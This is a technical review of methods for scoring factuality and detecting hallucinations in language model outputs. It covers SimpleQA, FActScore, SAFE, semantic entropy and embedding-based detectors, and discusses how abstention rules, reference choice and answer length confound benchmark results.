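A judge model that is given the reference answer can do better, because it can compare facts and ignore wording. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used this approach for SimpleQA, which they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people agreed on independently. The judge grades a response as correct if it contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it, and as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. If the response doesn't give the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it either, the judge grades it as not attempted. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, they disagreed with the judge on two.

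Under these definitions, "330 metres" is correct, "350 m" is incorrect and "I don't know" is not attempted. Saying that Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon should also count as not attempted, since it neither gives the tower's height nor contradicts it. A model can therefore have a high share of unattempted questions because it is cautious or because it goes off topic.

Numbers need a further rule, because few people would call 331 m a hallucination when the reference is 330 m. The original instructions required answers to match the reference to its last significant figure, so for "120k" the judge accepted 115k but not 113k. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions, instead includes an acceptable range in each numerical reference where some variation is reasonable. For lengths and similar quantities between about 50 and 10,000, the margin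 is roughly 1%. With a reference of 330 m, answers from about 327 to 333 m would be accepted, and both 324 m and 350 m would be rejected. The 5% margin used for very large quantities would allow the outdated 324 m. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) handles precision with a fourth grade, partially correct. If the reference for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

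How a hedged answer is scored also depends on the rules. SimpleQA's original instructions marked a response as incorrect if it listed several candidates and some were wrong. Haas and colleagues mark such a response as not attempted unless it settles on one candidate, which the judge then grades. "Either 330 m or 350 m" therefore changes from incorrect to not attempted, and a model that often answers this way gets a lower error rate without any change in its behaviour.

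### What abstention does to the score

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 25 wrong and declines to answer 15, while model B gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but B makes 15 more false statements, a difference that several other measures capture.

Wei and colleagues compute the share of correct answers among attempted questions and combine it with overall accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n unattempted questions, the F-score is 2c/(2c + 2i + n). *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a non-hallucination rate, the share of abstentions among all responses that are not correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the share of correct answers minus k times the share of wrong ones, where k is the penalty for a wrong answer.

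| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate | 25% | 40% |
| Correct among attempted | 71% | 60% |
| F-score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Non-hallucination rate | 37.5% | 0% |
| Penalty score with k = 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

The F-score still rewards some guessing. Answering a question that a model would otherwise decline raises its expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. This threshold is lower than the 50% confidence at which Wei and colleagues show that a model gains by answering. For model A, it is 0.32. If A guessed on all 15 declined questions and got 5 right, its F-score would rise from 0.649 to 0.650, while its false statements would rise from 25 to 35.

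Models with nearly the same F-score can give wrong answers at very different rates. In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, so it got about 16% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% correctly, so it got about 69% wrong.

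Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) if it answers, so it should answer only if p is at least k/(k + 1). With k = 4, that threshold is 80%. The choice of k must depend on how the model is used, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* applies the penalty afterwards, without telling the tested systems about it, so it measures how readily they decline by default.

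Some tests count a true answer as a failure. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* gives models passages in which a false name replaces the right one, and scores them on whether they decline to answer. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory fails, although the paper reports such cases separately. The score measures how a model handles unreliable input, not whether its output is true.

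### FActScore

A single grade for a whole biography or essay is too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Its score therefore treats each piece as a separate "atomic claim".

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) details the four steps of the automatic version. A language model first splits each sentence into atomic claims. A search model then retrieves the five Wikipedia passages most relevant to each claim. A second language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?". An answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. If Wikipedia supports 8 of an answer's 10 claims, the answer scores 0.8.

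Min and colleagues first had human annotators check biographies that three models wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. These scores exclude prompts that a model declined (about 14% for ChatGPT), so a model can raise its score by declining the prompts it would answer least accurately.

The figures also mix truth with topical relevance. Annotators marked some claims as irrelevant to the prompt, often because PerplexityAI had copied unrelated search results. The published scores match the share of all claims that were supported, which counts irrelevant claims as failures. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise PerplexityAI from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT from 58.3% to about 65%, based on the published label shares. About half of PerplexityAI's apparent factual errors were departures from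 the topic or claims that depended on an earlier error.

Retrieval brings automatic scoring much closer to human scoring, because a model judging without it may have learned the same errors that appear in the answer. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without retrieval, it estimated a score of 82.1%, almost twice the human figure. When it was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

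Min and colleagues report that the best automatic version comes within 2 percentage points of the human score. The score is an average over many claims, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model combined with a second check, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims. The smaller model's mistakes were more balanced, so for some systems its overall score was closer to the human one. Such cancellation is acceptable for ranking models but not for flagging individual false statements. On that harder task, Wang and colleagues report that a GPT-4 verifier with Google search reached an F1 of only 0.63 in finding false claims.

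The choice of verifier also affects how high the scores are. Lage and Ostermann replaced the original models with openly available ones and scored the same biographies again. The ranking of ten language models stayed the same, and the correlation with the original scores exceeded 0.99. But GPT-4's biographies, which had scored 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original versions, scored 50.1%. FActScores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same verifier.

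### SAFE and F1 at K

A model could get a perfect FActScore by writing a single sentence that is easy to get right. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), published in 2024, adds a reward for length. As *PASS-FC* (2025) describes it, SAFE splits a response into self-contained claims, removes those irrelevant to the prompt, and checks the rest with a series of Google searches. A language model writes the queries and reasons about the results.

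Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, set out the score that goes with it. If S of an answer's N claims have support, and K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, then

precision = S/N, recall = min(S/K, 1), F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the score is 0 if S is 0. For an answer with 10 claims, 8 of them true, and K = 16, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 at K is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

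An answer with 32 claims, 16 of them false, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 at K is 0.67. That is higher than the first answer's score, even though the first answer contains only 2 false statements. F1 at K combines accuracy and informativeness, so it is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements.

The result also depends on K, which *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models it compares. If the other models wrote half as much and K fell to 8, the first answer's score would rise from 0.62 to 0.89. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the tested models' behaviour cannot show how much a good answer should contain. This form of recall also counts any true claim, so an answer that made 16 true statements about the tower's lifts would get full recall even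 if it never mentioned the tower's height.

Jafari and colleagues instead extract a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and measure recall, the share of these facts that the answer covers. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic, and these ratings become weights. Suppose the list contains the tower's height with weight 1, its location with weight 0.75 and the maker of its lifts with weight 0.25. An answer that covers only the location and the lift maker has a plain recall of 0.67 and a weighted recall of 0.5.

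Splitting text into claims can distort all of these scores. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number", along with comparisons and opinions that no search could confirm. They also found that it turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, which gave that sentence four times the weight. Their method extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and annotators preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of cases.

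### What the reference decides

FActScore and RAGAS faithfulness use the same formula but check statements against different texts. For example, an answer might say "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, opened in 1889 and is 324 m tall" when the 2020 passage gives only the location and the height.

| Claim | Support in the 2020 passage | Support in a current encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|
| It stands in Paris | yes | yes |
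| It opened in 1889 | no | yes |
| It is 324 m tall | yes | no |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two columns have equal scores, but different claims fail in each because the formula measures source support in the first and comes close to measuring truth in the second. Min and colleagues explicitly define support relative to a source that users trust, and do not claim to measure truth in general. They also assume that the source never conflicts with itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim.

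A claim can be true even when the reference doesn't support it, because no reference is complete. Song and colleagues asked annotators to check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. A score with only two labels, supported and unsupported, would count the 135 inconclusive claims as errors along with the 9 contradicted ones. Jafari and colleagues likewise found that unsupported claims were far more common than contradicted ones. They measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini's biographies of 183 people, while the much older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% under FActScore for the same people. Much of the gap probably comes from missing evidence, because they checked every claim against documents retrieved once for the whole prompt, while FActScore searches again for each claim.

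Wikipedia has the same problem on a smaller scale. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another 7 were missing from a relevant page that would probably have included them if true. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. Search snippets also cause errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

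Reference answers can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sites disagreed on the answers to others, such as the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Haas and colleagues removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources and then added the acceptable ranges for numbers. Over these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model had not changed. This 4.4-point rise is larger than the 3.3-point gap between first and second place in their final ranking (55.6 and 52.3).

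FactReasoner, a method from Marinescu and colleagues, combines evidence from conflicting sources. It uses a language model to estimate how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim and the other passages, then calculates the probability that the claim is true. In their example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, giving the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59 and reverses the verdict. The method works well when a source is mistaken but less well when one is out of date, because five passages from 2020 that agree on 324 m could outweigh one report from 2022.

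SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers may change, so that its reference answers don't become outdated. This rule would exclude "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" but allow a question about the tower's height when it opened. Because of this rule, the test provides little information about how often models repeat outdated facts.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Many questions have no reference to score answers against, but a model can answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its wording, and a program can check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that Besta and colleagues describe, is based on the assumption that a statement is more likely to be correct if repeated samples agree with it. One version compares sentences with BERTScore and another with an entailment model.

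Wei and colleagues tested the assumption by asking models each SimpleQA question 100 times. For every model, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. For OpenAI's o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 samples was correct about 70% of the time.

Counting identical answers fails when the wording varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

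SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over all groups.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples in the group. If all ten answers say 330 m in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If six say 330 m, three say 350 m and one says 300 m, the entropy is about 0.90.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using reference answers to decide which responses were wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from word sequences without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. But the grouping can be too fine. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged them.

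Longer texts need another step, because two biographies can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and, for each claim, have a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sample three new answers to each question and measure the entropy of these answers together with the original claim.

Measuring agreement between samples detects errors that vary from one sample to the next. When a model has no firm basis for an answer, many wrong answers are about equally likely, so repeated samples differ. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. Their example is a model that sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. An error that the model learned from its training data stays the same across samples. If the data ended in 2020, all ten samples may give "324 m", and the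 entropy will be 0 although the answer is now false. Taking more samples would not reveal the error. The same happens if the prompt contains the 2020 passage and the model follows it every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method does not guarantee factuality.

Comparing answers with an entailment model is slow, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair must be checked in both directions. An embedding model runs only once per answer. CheckEmbed, by Besta and colleagues, embeds each whole answer, computes the cosine for every pair and summarises the results in one number. They tested it on 238 biographical passages in which people had rated every sentence for accuracy. With the best embedding model, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 and a rank correlation of 0.762 with the human ratings. On the same two measures, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.741 and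 0.738 with an entailment model, but only 0.574 and 0.546 with BERTScore. With the weakest embedding model, CheckEmbed's Pearson correlation fell to 0.668.

A method from October 2026 uses embeddings in place of the entailment step in an entropy score. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, attach the question to each of ten sampled answers and embed the results. They link every pair of answers i and j with a weight that falls as the distance between the embeddings grows:

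wᵢⱼ = exp(−|eᵢ − eⱼ|² / (2σ²)).

The number σ controls how fast the weight falls. The method then treats the links as paths along which heat could spread and computes a table K of how much heat would flow between each pair of answers in a fixed time. It rescales K so that its diagonal sums to 1, then takes the entropy −Σ λ log λ of its eigenvalues λ, which show how far a few common patterns account for the whole table. Answers that lie close together produce one dominant eigenvalue and a low entropy. With the published settings, ten identical answers score about 1.30 and ten unrelated ones about 2.30, so unlike semantic entropy, the score does not fall to 0 when all the answers agree.

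The method's average AUROC across 30 combinations of question sets and models was 0.793, the highest of the methods tested, though it roughly tied with semantic entropy in direct comparisons. All the models were from 2023 and had about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current ones. The best σ was 0.1, the smallest value Sankalpana and colleagues tried.

That small σ helps explain why comparing the answers' embeddings with each other can work, even though comparing them with the question's embedding fails to separate "330 m" from "350 m". For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.98 gives a weight of only 0.14, and a cosine of 0.9 gives almost 0. Small differences in cosine therefore become large differences in weight, and these are informative because all the texts answer the same question and only their disagreement matters. The comparison still cannot show which answer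 is right, since ten copies of "324 m" get the same 1.30 as ten copies of "330 m".

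## Tests with errors of a known kind

To find out which fault a score responds to, researchers need outputs whose faults are already known. Labelling natural outputs is slow, and the labels are uncertain. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares judge models with human annotators on 900 answers. The three judges that agreed best with the main annotator disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one number in a correct answer, because the change determines the label.

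Constructed errors also let the researcher change one property and keep the others fixed. Replacing "330 m" with "350 m" makes an answer false without changing its topic. Pairing the question about the tower's height with a correct answer about Eiffel's birthplace changes the topic but keeps the answer true. A score that changes only in the second case measures topic. A construction can also change something the researcher didn't intend, such as the answer's length, and a detector may respond to that change instead of the error. Because the researcher chooses the mix of errors, the test doesn't measure how often a deployed system makes each kind.

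### One fault at a time

Yeats and colleagues built their responses from a template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They started from 550 correct question-and-answer pairs: 400 on multiplication, 70 on the years of historical events and 80 on counting how often a word occurs in a sequence. To make a response false, they added an offset to the number, at three levels of severity. In multiplication, the offsets ranged from 1–9 at the lowest level to 100–999 at the highest. To make a response irrelevant, they kept the response and changed the user's question. In the most severe cases, the new question came from another domain, so a user might ask for the year of a famous event and receive the correct product of 46 and 53.

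They fed each question and response to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as if the model had written the response itself, and recorded its internal states. At each of the model's 32 layers, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. For m tokens, let G be the table of dot products between their hidden states, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Two of the statistics are

hidden score = (1/m) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

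matrix entropy = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

The hidden score and the matrix entropy both grow as the hidden states spread out in more directions, but only the hidden score depends on how large their values are. Doubling every value in the hidden states multiplies each eigenvalue by 4, which raises the hidden score by log 4, or about 1.39, and leaves the matrix entropy unchanged. The third statistic, the attention score, averages the logarithm of the weight each token places on itself when the model combines information across tokens. None of the three needs a document or a reference answer. The table gives their AUROCs.

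| Test | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, all domains | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Largest factual errors, all domains | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Largest factual errors, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Largest factual errors, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Largest factual errors, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Across all domains, the statistics detect irrelevance well but detect false numbers hardly better than guessing. Each figure comes from whichever layer worked best in that test, so even a useless statistic would probably score slightly above 0.5.

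The template makes irrelevance easy to detect. A correct response quotes the user's question word for word, while an irrelevant one quotes a different question, so a program that only compared the two questions would get a perfect score. The irrelevance figures also cover only the most severe level, where the quoted question comes from another domain. Yeats and colleagues also built milder cases, such as answering 46 × 53 when the user asked for 46 × 51, but report no AUROCs for them.

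The confidence tests also introduce a factual error. Yeats and colleagues simulate doubt by inserting "probably", "maybe" or, at the highest level, "not", which makes a correct answer false, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is not 2438". Across all domains, the statistics detected these responses with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69, only slightly better than they detected wrong numbers.

The drop from 0.92 in multiplication to 0.57 overall has a simple cause: the statistics differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers. Suppose right and wrong products had typical scores of 5 and 6, and right and wrong dates 8 and 9. Any threshold that separated the products would flag all the dates. Yeats and colleagues therefore compare each response with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response, compute the statistic for all six versions,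 and use

f* = (f − μ) / s,

where f is the statistic for the original response, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the six versions. For the smallest factual errors in all domains together, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96, of matrix entropy from 0.55 to 0.96, and of the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89. The hidden states did contain information about which number was right, but the differences between domains had swamped it.

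Part of the gain may come from an overlap between the errors and the alterations. If the correct number is 2438 and the response gives 2439, subtracting 1 makes one of the six altered versions correct. In the counting domain this happens with every error at the lowest level, because all of them are off by exactly 1. But the overlap can't explain the whole gain, because the normalised hidden score also separated larger errors well, and for most of those none of the six versions is correct.

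The method relies on the model's own knowledge to make the right number stand out, so it should work less well on facts the model doesn't know. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small language models. Their internal states separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.795 on facts they often knew, and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. By the same reasoning, if a model had learned the tower's old height, "324 m" would probably stand out as the right answer. Names are also harder to alter than numbers, because the user needs a list of plausible alternatives, and longer answers add the step of locating the claim to alter.

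Another way to produce errors is to choose prompts that should provoke them. Korun (2026, *From Prerequisites to Predictions*) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 15 nearly empty prompts such as "It is", 15 ambiguous ones such as "She picked up the bat and", and 15 that combined technical terms the model had almost certainly never seen together. Over 20 repetitions, the embedding vectors of the words that followed the technical prompts often differed in length from the rest. Continuations of the empty and ambiguous prompts differed significantly from each other in at most 3 of the 20 runs. This method controls the prompt but doesn't guarantee an error, since a continuation of "It is" may contain nothing false. Korun also found that treating every generated token as an independent observation, when there were only 15 prompts of each kind, overstated statistical significance by a factor of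 4 to 16. The same risk arises in any test set that derives many items from a few originals.

### A threshold that must catch 95% of errors

Sinha tested one score on four datasets, only two of which contain constructed errors. The score doesn't use the question. It averages how far the answer's embedding is from the supplied documents, how weakly they entail it, and the share of its words that have no match in them. Sinha set the threshold for each dataset to catch about 95% of the errors.

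| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Errors caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | outputs of several models, labelled by people | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3, labelled by people | 97% | 50% |

The result on Natural Questions shows that the score detects a change of subject. A swapped answer concerns something else, so the document neither resembles it nor implies it. The false positive rates in the other rows are high partly because the test requires catching 95% of errors. Flagging 95% of all answers at random would meet that requirement with a false positive rate of 95%. The rate on RAGTruth is therefore slightly better than guessing, and it rests on only 65 good outputs. On WikiBio, 92% of the 238 biographies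 contain errors, which leaves about 19 good ones. The score is worse than guessing only on HaluEval, and it remains worse when fewer errors have to be caught. When it catches 81% of the errors, it wrongly flags 90% of the good answers.

Even a useful detector can look poor when its threshold is set to catch 95% of errors. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 has a false positive rate of about 68% at that threshold.

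Sinha contrasts these results with a judge model that had a false positive rate of only 7% on HaluEval. The abstract calls the judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper model, and it caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha's embedding-based score would wrongly flag about 78% of good answers if its threshold were loosened to catch about the same share of errors, so the fair comparison is 7% with 78%. A detector as good as the judge would wrongly flag about 39% of good answers if it had to catch 95% of the errors, on the bell-curve assumption. The judge is clearly better, but the gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures of 7% and 100%.

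Entailment models failed on HaluEval too, not just embeddings. The entailment part of the score, used alone, had a false positive rate of 100%, and a combination of two entailment models had a rate of 57%. Many correct answers in HaluEval are bare names, and a name alone isn't a statement that a document could imply. Adding the question to the entailment model's input, as Sardana did with HHEM, might have helped.

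In explaining the differences between datasets, Sinha wrongly says that the score's direction is reversed on WikiBio because hallucinations there score higher than good answers. Hallucinations also score higher on HaluEval, by 0.03 on average, and the gap on WikiBio is just wider, at about 0.10. Sinha uses the supposed reversal to distinguish the crude inventions of older models from the plausible errors of newer ones, and infers that embedding-based detection will get worse as models improve. A reading of 30 examples from each set supports the distinction. The forecast has much weaker support, because ChatGPT was instructed to write HaluEval's errors, and these may not resemble the errors it makes by accident. On RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, the false positive rate was 89% for OpenAI's models and 86% for the weaker Llama 2 models, a negligible difference in a sample of 65 good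 outputs.

### Errors that a person made up

Marín sorts errors by where the answer's embedding lies. Unfaithful answers stay near the question and make little use of the context. Confabulations bring in foreign content, such as an invented institution, which moves them outside the region of sensible answers. Errors within the frame keep the vocabulary, names and sentence form of the correct answer but get the fact wrong, as "350 m" does. Marín predicts that the Semantic Grounding Index will detect unfaithful answers and the Directional Grounding Index will detect confabulations, but that no such angle-based measure will detect errors within the frame.

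The prediction about unfaithful answers is partly true by definition, because Marín defines them as answers with a Semantic Grounding Index below 1. A test has to check whether answers labelled false for other reasons also have a low index. On the 10,000 answers from HaluEval, good answers averaged an index of 1.18 and false ones 0.91. The index had an average AUROC of 0.805 over five embedding models, compared with 0.748 for an entailment model and 0.941 for the plain cosine between question and answer.

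Marín suspected that false answers written on request are unusually easy to detect, and so collected answers from a person without expert knowledge, who answered 212 questions from memory and made something up when memory failed. The questions covered nine fields, including programming, finance and medicine. Marín took the correct answers from authoritative sources and kept the lengths of the two answers in each pair within 20% of each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. A pair counted as detected if the correct answer had a higher cosine similarity to the question than the false one, so guessing would give 50%. The ranges in the table cover four embedding models.

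| Writer of the false answers | Pairs detected |
|---|---|
| A person, from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on request | 73–76% |
| ChatGPT, on request (HaluEval) | 88–97% |

Marín attributes the high rate on HaluEval to traces left in the text by the instruction to write something false. But Claude was given the same kind of instruction, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, which counts against this explanation. Some other property of HaluEval must account for most of the difference.

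In the human-written false answers, the cosine largely detects drift in topic, so it more often misses false answers that stay on topic. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described correcting protein folding, which brought in words from a neighbouring part of biology. When asked about GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL, the writer gave it the wrong function but kept to database vocabulary. The detection rate was 87.8% in fields where false answers tended to bring in outside vocabulary, as in the CRISPR case, and 56.9% in fields where they kept to the expected template.

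One English speaker wrote all the human-written answers, and another person might invent answers differently. An entailment model detected only 57.5% of the same pairs, but that result means little because Marín gave the model the question and the answer without any source text, and a question doesn't imply its answer, whether the answer is true or false.

For errors within the frame, Marín used TruthfulQA, which provides a true answer and a common misconception for each of 817 questions. The cosine with the question had an AUROC of 0.365, so it tended to be higher for the false answers. The entailment model did worse still, at 0.311. The Directional Grounding Index was close to chance, at 0.535, on answers not used to set its reference direction.

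However, a classifier trained directly on the embeddings reached 0.731 on the same answers. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged. That is plausible, but style could also explain why the cosine failed, in which case the dataset shows little about whether embeddings can represent truth. Marín nevertheless concludes that a detector based on the angles between such embeddings "cannot, in principle" catch errors within the frame. This goes beyond the evidence, and Marín says in the same paper that a proof for arbitrary contrastive models is still open.

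Marín also compared the Directional Grounding Index with the entailment model on three sets of human-labelled claims. On 900 claims from ExpertQA, which specialists had checked, the entailment model had an AUROC of 0.452 and the index scored 0.243 higher. On 81 passages from FELM the two were about equal, and on 102 sentences from WikiBio the index scored 0.131 lower. Marín attributes the lower score to WikiBio's mix of inventions and small substitutions, because the index cannot detect the substitutions. This is plausible, since the annotation rules treat any incorrect detail as a major inaccuracy, but it remains a hypothesis because Marín inferred it from those rules and not from labels for the two types of error.

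### Why HaluEval gives opposite results

On HaluEval, Marín's cosine has an AUROC of 0.941, while Sinha's embedding score flags every good answer. The strict threshold can't explain the difference by itself. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a score with an AUROC of 0.941 would flag only about 29% of the good answers when set to catch 95% of the errors.

Marín's score compares the answer with the question, and Sinha's compares it with the supplied document. This matters because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers mostly as long sentences, while the correct answers are mostly short names, as Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashAttention with Statistics*. Counting the words in an answer, without reading the question or the document, distinguishes false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.970.

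Answer length could explain both results. A full sentence usually repeats some of the question's wording, while a bare name does not, so the false answers should lie closer to the question. The cosine would then separate the two groups very well if high values are treated as a sign of error. A full sentence should also resemble the document more than a bare name does. Under Sinha's score, many false answers would then appear better supported than the correct ones, which fits the score's worse-than-guessing results.

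One of Marín's figures conflicts with this account. The detection rate of 88–97% counts pairs in which the *correct* answer is closer to the question. If that is right, the false answers are farther from the question, and because their Semantic Grounding Index is also lower, they must be farther from the document too. For example, a correct answer 50° from the question and 42° from the document has an index of 1.19, and a false one at 76° and 83° has an index of 0.92, both close to Marín's averages. Their cosines with the document would then be 0.74 and 0.12, a difference that Sinha's score would almost certainly detect. Either Marín's paper gives the wrong direction for the HaluEval rate or the two researchers prepared the answers differently, but the published figures don't show which.

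Running Marín's and Sinha's scores on a subset balanced for length would show how much of the 0.941 depends on length. Volodichev and colleagues made such a subset by keeping equal numbers of correct and false answers at every length, which left 1,108 of the 10,000 answers and reduced the AUROC of word count to exactly 0.500. Until that is done, high scores on the full dataset are weak evidence that a method detects unsupported or false content. Sinha's argument that the judge's success proves the task can be solved by reasoning about facts is also weak, because word count separates the answers better than the judge does. Under the bell-curve assumption, word count would catch 95% of the errors with about 16% false positives.

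Another paired dataset has the same problem as HaluEval. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, in which the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a Mistral model's incorrect answers also tended to be longer, even when it hadn't been asked for errors, and that length alone often performed as well as more elaborate detectors. A detector that relies on length might therefore work for a while, but it wouldn't be measuring truth or source support, and it would stop working if the developer told the model to be brief.

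### True and false capitals

Sinha describes factual errors as invisible to embeddings, and Marín reaches a similar conclusion about errors within the frame. A test from June 2026 suggests otherwise. In *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026) propose a score for how much new and relevant information a conversation adds. To test how the score handles false statements, they wrote matched pairs of true and false answers from lists of known facts. One answer might name Berlin as the capital of Germany, and its counterpart would name a different city in the same sentence. A language model then paraphrased the answers, with instructions to keep the names unchanged.

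With a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, the true answer scored higher in about 66% of pairs under mild settings and in up to 93% under the best ones. He and colleagues found the best settings by trying many on the same pairs, so 93% is probably optimistic. That concern applies less to a 4-billion-parameter model, with which the true answer scored higher in nearly all pairs across many settings. A very small model with about 2 million parameters did worse.

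The score is not a plain cosine. It gives each sentence of the answer a weight w = cos(q, z)^β, where q and z are the embeddings of the question and the sentence, and sets w to 0 if the cosine is negative. For an answer of one sentence whose embedding has length 1, the published settings give

score = ½ log(1 + 4w).

With β = 1, a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.72 and a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.67. The higher cosine gives the higher score for every positive β, so changing β could not improve the result. But the result did improve in the experiment, so some answers must have had several sentences, or embeddings of different lengths. With several sentences, the score is also higher when they differ from one another. The test therefore doesn't show that a cosine alone would rank Berlin higher. But the score uses only embeddings of the question and the answer, so those embeddings must contain something that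 correlates with truth.

That something is probably association, which contrastive training rewards. "Germany" appears with "Berlin" far more often than with another country's capital. The notation suggests that He and colleagues took each false name from the same list as the true ones, so a typical error would be to call Paris the capital of Germany. This brings France into an answer about Germany, much as the CRISPR answer brought in protein folding. Marín's example of Sydney and Canberra is harder, because Sydney is also strongly associated with Australia.

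The same mechanism should favour the false answer when the usual association is wrong. Text written before 2022 usually gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 m, so an embedding model trained on such text might well prefer that outdated figure. Common misconceptions are associations too, which could be another reason cosine similarity did poorly on TruthfulQA. Embeddings can carry a factual signal for familiar facts, and more so in larger models, it seems, so the claim that they carry none is too strong. But the signal follows what people usually write.

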